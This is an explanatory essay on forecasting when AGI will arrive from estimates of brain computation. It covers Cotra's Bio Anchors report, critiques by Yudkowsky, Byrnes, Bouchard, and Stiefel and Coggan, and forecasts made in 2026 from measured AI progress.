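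Comparing running speeds also leaves out training. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) points out in *Biological Anchors* that training GPT-3 on the sort of computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years.

Kurzweil could still be right that a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Several forecasters now expect AI at least that capable by then. If he is right, the price of a home computer will have had little to do with it, because AI companies train their models in data centres that cost billions.

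### A lifetime of computation

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford that much computation. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The simplest of its estimates is the lifetime anchor, the computation that one brain performs while it grows up and learns:

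10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs in a billion seconds (about 32 years), or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, reports that Cotra priced a training run of this size at about $10 million in 2019, and that AlphaStar had already used about a tenth as much compute. Cotra then multiplied the total by a factor for how much worse engineers' designs are than the brain's. Byrnes gives a central value of 1,000 for that factor, which raises the anchor to 10²⁷ FLOP.

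Forecasters can't infer this factor from the brain. *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports a criticism by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who quotes a figure of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. Cotra had drawn on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a V100 chip with the brain. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these would have given a similar result 20 years earlier or later, so they don't measure how good learning algorithms were in 2020.

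Training runs have since far exceeded the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the anchor, and that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, 500 times the anchor. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a human lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data, the largest run of late 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

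A lifetime's worth of computation, then, isn't enough to produce AGI with the methods companies use, but the brain's example suggests that it is enough with the brain's method and whatever a baby inherits. That much computation has also become cheap. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by Steven Byrnes, put the cost of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000. At that price, 10²⁴ FLOP costs under $700,000, about a fifteenth of Cotra's figure for 2019.

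Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight, and gave more to anchors that use the brain to estimate the size of the model. In the version Alexander describes, a human-level model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If each parameter accounts for about 10 FLOP/s, the model has 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Scaling laws then suggest how many training examples it needs. The total training computation also depends on how long the model must act before it gets feedback, since an example that lasts an hour takes 3,600 times as much computation as one that lasts a second. The highest anchor, based on evolution, is the computation done by all animals' nervous systems throughout their evolutionary history, which came to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

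Combining these gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Why the date slipped

Cotra had moved her median date to 2040 by 2022, and most forecasters now think the 2050s are too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) traces the main error to a number unrelated to the brain.

Forecasters in this tradition measure progress in effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023. Epoch AI's data show 10.7-fold growth a year, because computation alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a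 fixed score had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, but Cotra guessed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Cotra also said that this part of the model had received the least research.

Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about 12 orders of magnitude. That would take nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. As long as growth stays this fast, a thousandfold error in how much computation the brain's example implies would move the forecast date by only three to five years.

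When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave a date of 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but agreement with other forecasts doesn't confirm the date. Nobody can test the threshold that Cotra took from the brain until someone builds the AI in question.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the method was unsound whatever numbers went into it. In his essay, an imagined series of conversations with forecasters, he compares computation to energy. Nobody would predict that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation in different ways too, so forecasters can't use the amount a brain needs to predict how much a machine of unknown design will need.

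He also expected researchers to find new methods. If existing methods would pay off only in the 2050s, people would have decades to find something better, so a forecast based on existing methods would be too late. He accepted that AGI would arrive eventually, since brains show that the problem can be solved, but he thought hardly anyone correctly predicts when a new technology will arrive until it is about two years away.

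The parallel with watts shows that matching the brain on one resource isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive, but it is a weaker argument for ignoring computation altogether. Lack of a 20-watt power supply never held AI back, whereas language models have improved fairly predictably as companies trained them with more computation.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of Cotra's report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that engineers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way the model supposes, by brute-force trial and error with enormous amounts of computation. But if that method would work, the date when it becomes affordable is roughly the latest that transformative AI would arrive, and any better method would bring it sooner. He made the same point in a reply to Yudkowsky.

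Such a latest date holds only if trial and error is enough to produce AGI. Yudkowsky objected that researchers, through ignorance, might need more computation than evolution did, so AGI could arrive after that date. Someone who already expects a better method than trial and error also learns little from a forecast that AGI will probably arrive before 2100.

Alexander thinks events have fit Cotra's picture better than Yudkowsky's. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and progress has mostly followed measurable trends. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first is happening. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky on method and mentions that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept Cotra's model but dropped the biological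 anchors. He could do this because the model only needs an estimate of how much more effective computation AGI will take, which forecasters can base on what existing AI systems can do.

### Byrnes's single graphics card

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) treats the brain as evidence that there is a method that needs much less compute. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. He also argues that the instructions for the whole brain must fit in a small genome, and that evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans with this brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that nobody has discovered it, and that language models don't have it.

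He expects human-level AI of this kind to need about one consumer graphics card, for training as well as for running. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he bases the requirement for running it on Carlsmith's estimate of how many spikes reach synapses each second. He lowers the top of that range to 10¹⁴ and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of incompressible learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory.

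One commenter objected that a graphics card doesn't run neural circuits the way a brain does, and that fetching a weight for every spike would take about 100 times the card's memory bandwidth. Byrnes doesn't expect the program to copy the brain synapse by synapse, so this shortfall may not apply, but his estimate then depends on a program that nobody has written.

Training on one card would also be slow. Byrnes expects training to take about a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 nearly eight years. If the work could be divided, a thousand cards would finish in three days, and they would have cost about $1.6 million at their launch price.

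Byrnes thinks that once a system of this kind does anything impressive, it might take between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. Progress could then be very sudden even if AI did nothing to speed up its own development. Tens of thousands of groups might be able to train such a system, so he thinks that monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. Training it would take about 500 times less compute than the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

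His argument does not show that an algorithm needing little hardware would also take little time to discover. The genome's 750 megabytes have room for almost 20 million lines of code at 40 characters a line. The algorithm could therefore be compact compared with the finished brain and still take decades to work out. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that it was simple enough to discover all at once. Another argued that researchers might already have most of it without recognising it in the cortex, since several quite different designs of language model perform about equally well.

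If Byrnes is right about the hardware, the date of AGI also no longer depends on it. A few supercomputers could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by 2005, so for two decades the missing ingredient has been an idea. Byrnes answers the objection that someone would have found it by now by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. AI later helped prove it, in November 2026. That fits his view that a long failure to solve a problem doesn't show that it can't be solved, but it also makes it harder to assume, as he does, that today's AI will be no more than an ordinary research tool in finding the next kind of AI. He expects AGI in 5 to 25 years, with little confidence.

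### Bouchard's contrary reading

The writer Yarrow Bouchard starts from the same gap in learning and concludes that AGI is far away. In late 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

Bouchard's main example is StarCraft II. By a deliberately generous estimate, a professional player has had 23 years of practice, while the program AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, about 2,600 times as long. (A lower figure of 13,300 years makes the ratio about 580.) Strategies in the game keep changing, and Bouchard thinks people would soon learn to beat a program that needed so much practice to adapt. Most work also keeps changing, and many jobs provide few examples to learn from. For privacy reasons, for instance, therapists rarely record their sessions. More computation wouldn't supply the missing examples, and Bouchard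 doubts that the world could generate enough electricity to train far larger systems by trial and error.

Bouchard and Byrnes both think that larger language models won't become AGI, but they disagree about what people's faster learning implies. Byrnes takes it as a sign that a much better algorithm exists and that someone could find it soon. Bouchard takes it as a measure of how much research remains, and sees no particular reason to expect a discovery within a few years. The brain shows that better learning is possible, but not how hard it will be to find the method, so it doesn't settle their disagreement about timing.

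Bouchard's tiny probability also depends on assuming that AGI must learn as efficiently as a person and that machines won't do so by 2032. The first assumption is doubtful if AGI means doing what people can do. People who replied to Bouchard argued that a machine much faster and cheaper than a worker could make up for learning less efficiently. Their argument is stronger for jobs that machines can practise easily than for jobs such as therapy.

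Later results have weakened the second premise. Bouchard wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, but at least one has since done so. GPT-6 Astra has also learned unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people need. Part of the argument still holds because models learn lasting skills inefficiently, but it no longer justifies odds of a thousand to one.

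### Energy as a barrier

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence on current kinds of chip would need more power than industrial society can supply. They multiply four numbers:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the brain's power, taken as 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined thinking the machine must match. The estimate uses 8 million, on the assumption that 1% of the world's 8 billion people plan and coordinate human affairs and spend 10% of their lives doing so. The last term, s, is the factor by which the machine must surpass those people, set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one.

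Nearly all of the answer comes from f. Stiefel and Coggan base it on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in molecular detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second in the life of 10 million neurons. They scaled this up to a human brain and corrected for the slow speed, which gave an f of 2.7 × 10¹⁴ and a total of

12 × (2.7 × 10¹⁴) × (8 × 10⁶) × 3 ≈ 8 × 10²² watts

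The United States could generate about 1.2 × 10¹² watts in 2022. Stiefel and Coggan also give a more favourable case, in which the machine has to surpass only one brain and its program is 1,000 times as efficient as the simulation. That machine would need 10¹³ watts, still about eight times American capacity.

Their arithmetic contains two mistakes. Eight hours is about 29,000 seconds, so the simulation ran about 29,000 times slower than a brain, but they use 300,000. They also say the scaled-up simulation's 2.7 gigawatts is 900 million times the brain's 12 watts, when it is 225 million times. Correcting both mistakes reduces f about fortyfold. The favourable case then needs about 230 gigawatts, a fifth of American capacity, so power is no longer an absolute barrier.

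A bigger problem is the premise behind f, that a machine must do as much computation as the brain. Stiefel and Coggan agree that it needn't copy the brain's structure, but they rule out reducing the computation through clever programming. At the simulation's rate, running a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, which is 400 million times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. An H100 is rated to do 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second on about 350 watts. If we use the H100's figures instead of the simulation's, the equation gives about one kilowatt for a machine three times as capable as one brain, and 8.4 gigawatts for one that must surpass 8 million people. Epoch AI and EPRI expect a single training run to draw about as much power as the larger machine by 2030.

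These are rated speeds for the chip alone, and the brain's large memory could raise the power a single machine needs by hundreds or thousands of times. But the two versions of the equation differ by 13 orders of magnitude. Without independent evidence that intelligence requires something close to a molecular simulation, the energy barrier is only as solid as that assumption. (Stiefel and Coggan don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle. They suggest building it with methods borrowed from biology.)

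An employer would care about the cost of getting a job done, not about matching the brain's efficiency. In the prize discussion, Byrnes assumed that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a machine that replaced someone paid $30 an hour could use 10,000 times the brain's power before its electricity bill matched the wage. If it worked ten times as fast, it could use 100,000 times the brain's power before losing its cost advantage. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* made a similar point about an estimate of $2,000 a year per AI agent, which is trivial for something that can do a person's work.

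Cannell uses the brain's energy efficiency to forecast both when AGI will arrive and how fast progress will be afterward. In *Brain Efficiency*, he reasons that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limits allow, hardware could keep improving a millionfold after matching it. That might take two decades, or much less if AI did the work. If the brain is already near those limits, AGI becomes feasible only when ordinary chips are also approaching them, so a sudden leap in hardware is less likely. This argument assumes that AGI can't arrive until chips are about as efficient as the brain. But a company willing to pay for a megawatt of power could use less efficient chips, and better software could still bring rapid progress on the same hardware.

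### What forecasters used in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, bases its forecast dates on measurements of AI systems. Its model still uses effective computation to measure progress, as Cotra's did, but sets the threshold without estimating how much computation the brain performs.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treated time horizons as the best single piece of evidence. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon by how long a skilled person needs for the longest tasks the model can usually complete. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons still depend on measurements of people, but they use the hours people need for a task, which are easier to observe than the computation in their brains.

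Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added methods based on companies' revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. After three doublings the excess is 4, which makes programmers five times as fast.

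Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mostly on a new estimate from METR. METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The simple models they list extrapolate research ability, uplift and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, without using any quantity taken from the brain.

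These forecasts also have missing steps, because they depend on recent trends continuing up to a level of ability no system has reached. Some also rely on employees' reports of how much AI helps them. Forecasts of this kind have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

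Forecasters who stress the brain's advantage can still expect AGI soon. Dwarkesh Patel argued in June that people learn on a different scaling curve from language models. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. The two views are compatible if companies can afford enough extra data and computation to make up for inefficient learning.

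Byrnes's forecast is harder to test against the same measurements. Time horizons and uplift track the systems that companies already use, so they could rise or stall whether or not anyone is close to the method he expects. If a small group discovered an algorithm using a few graphics cards, it might not show up in those trends until it worked.
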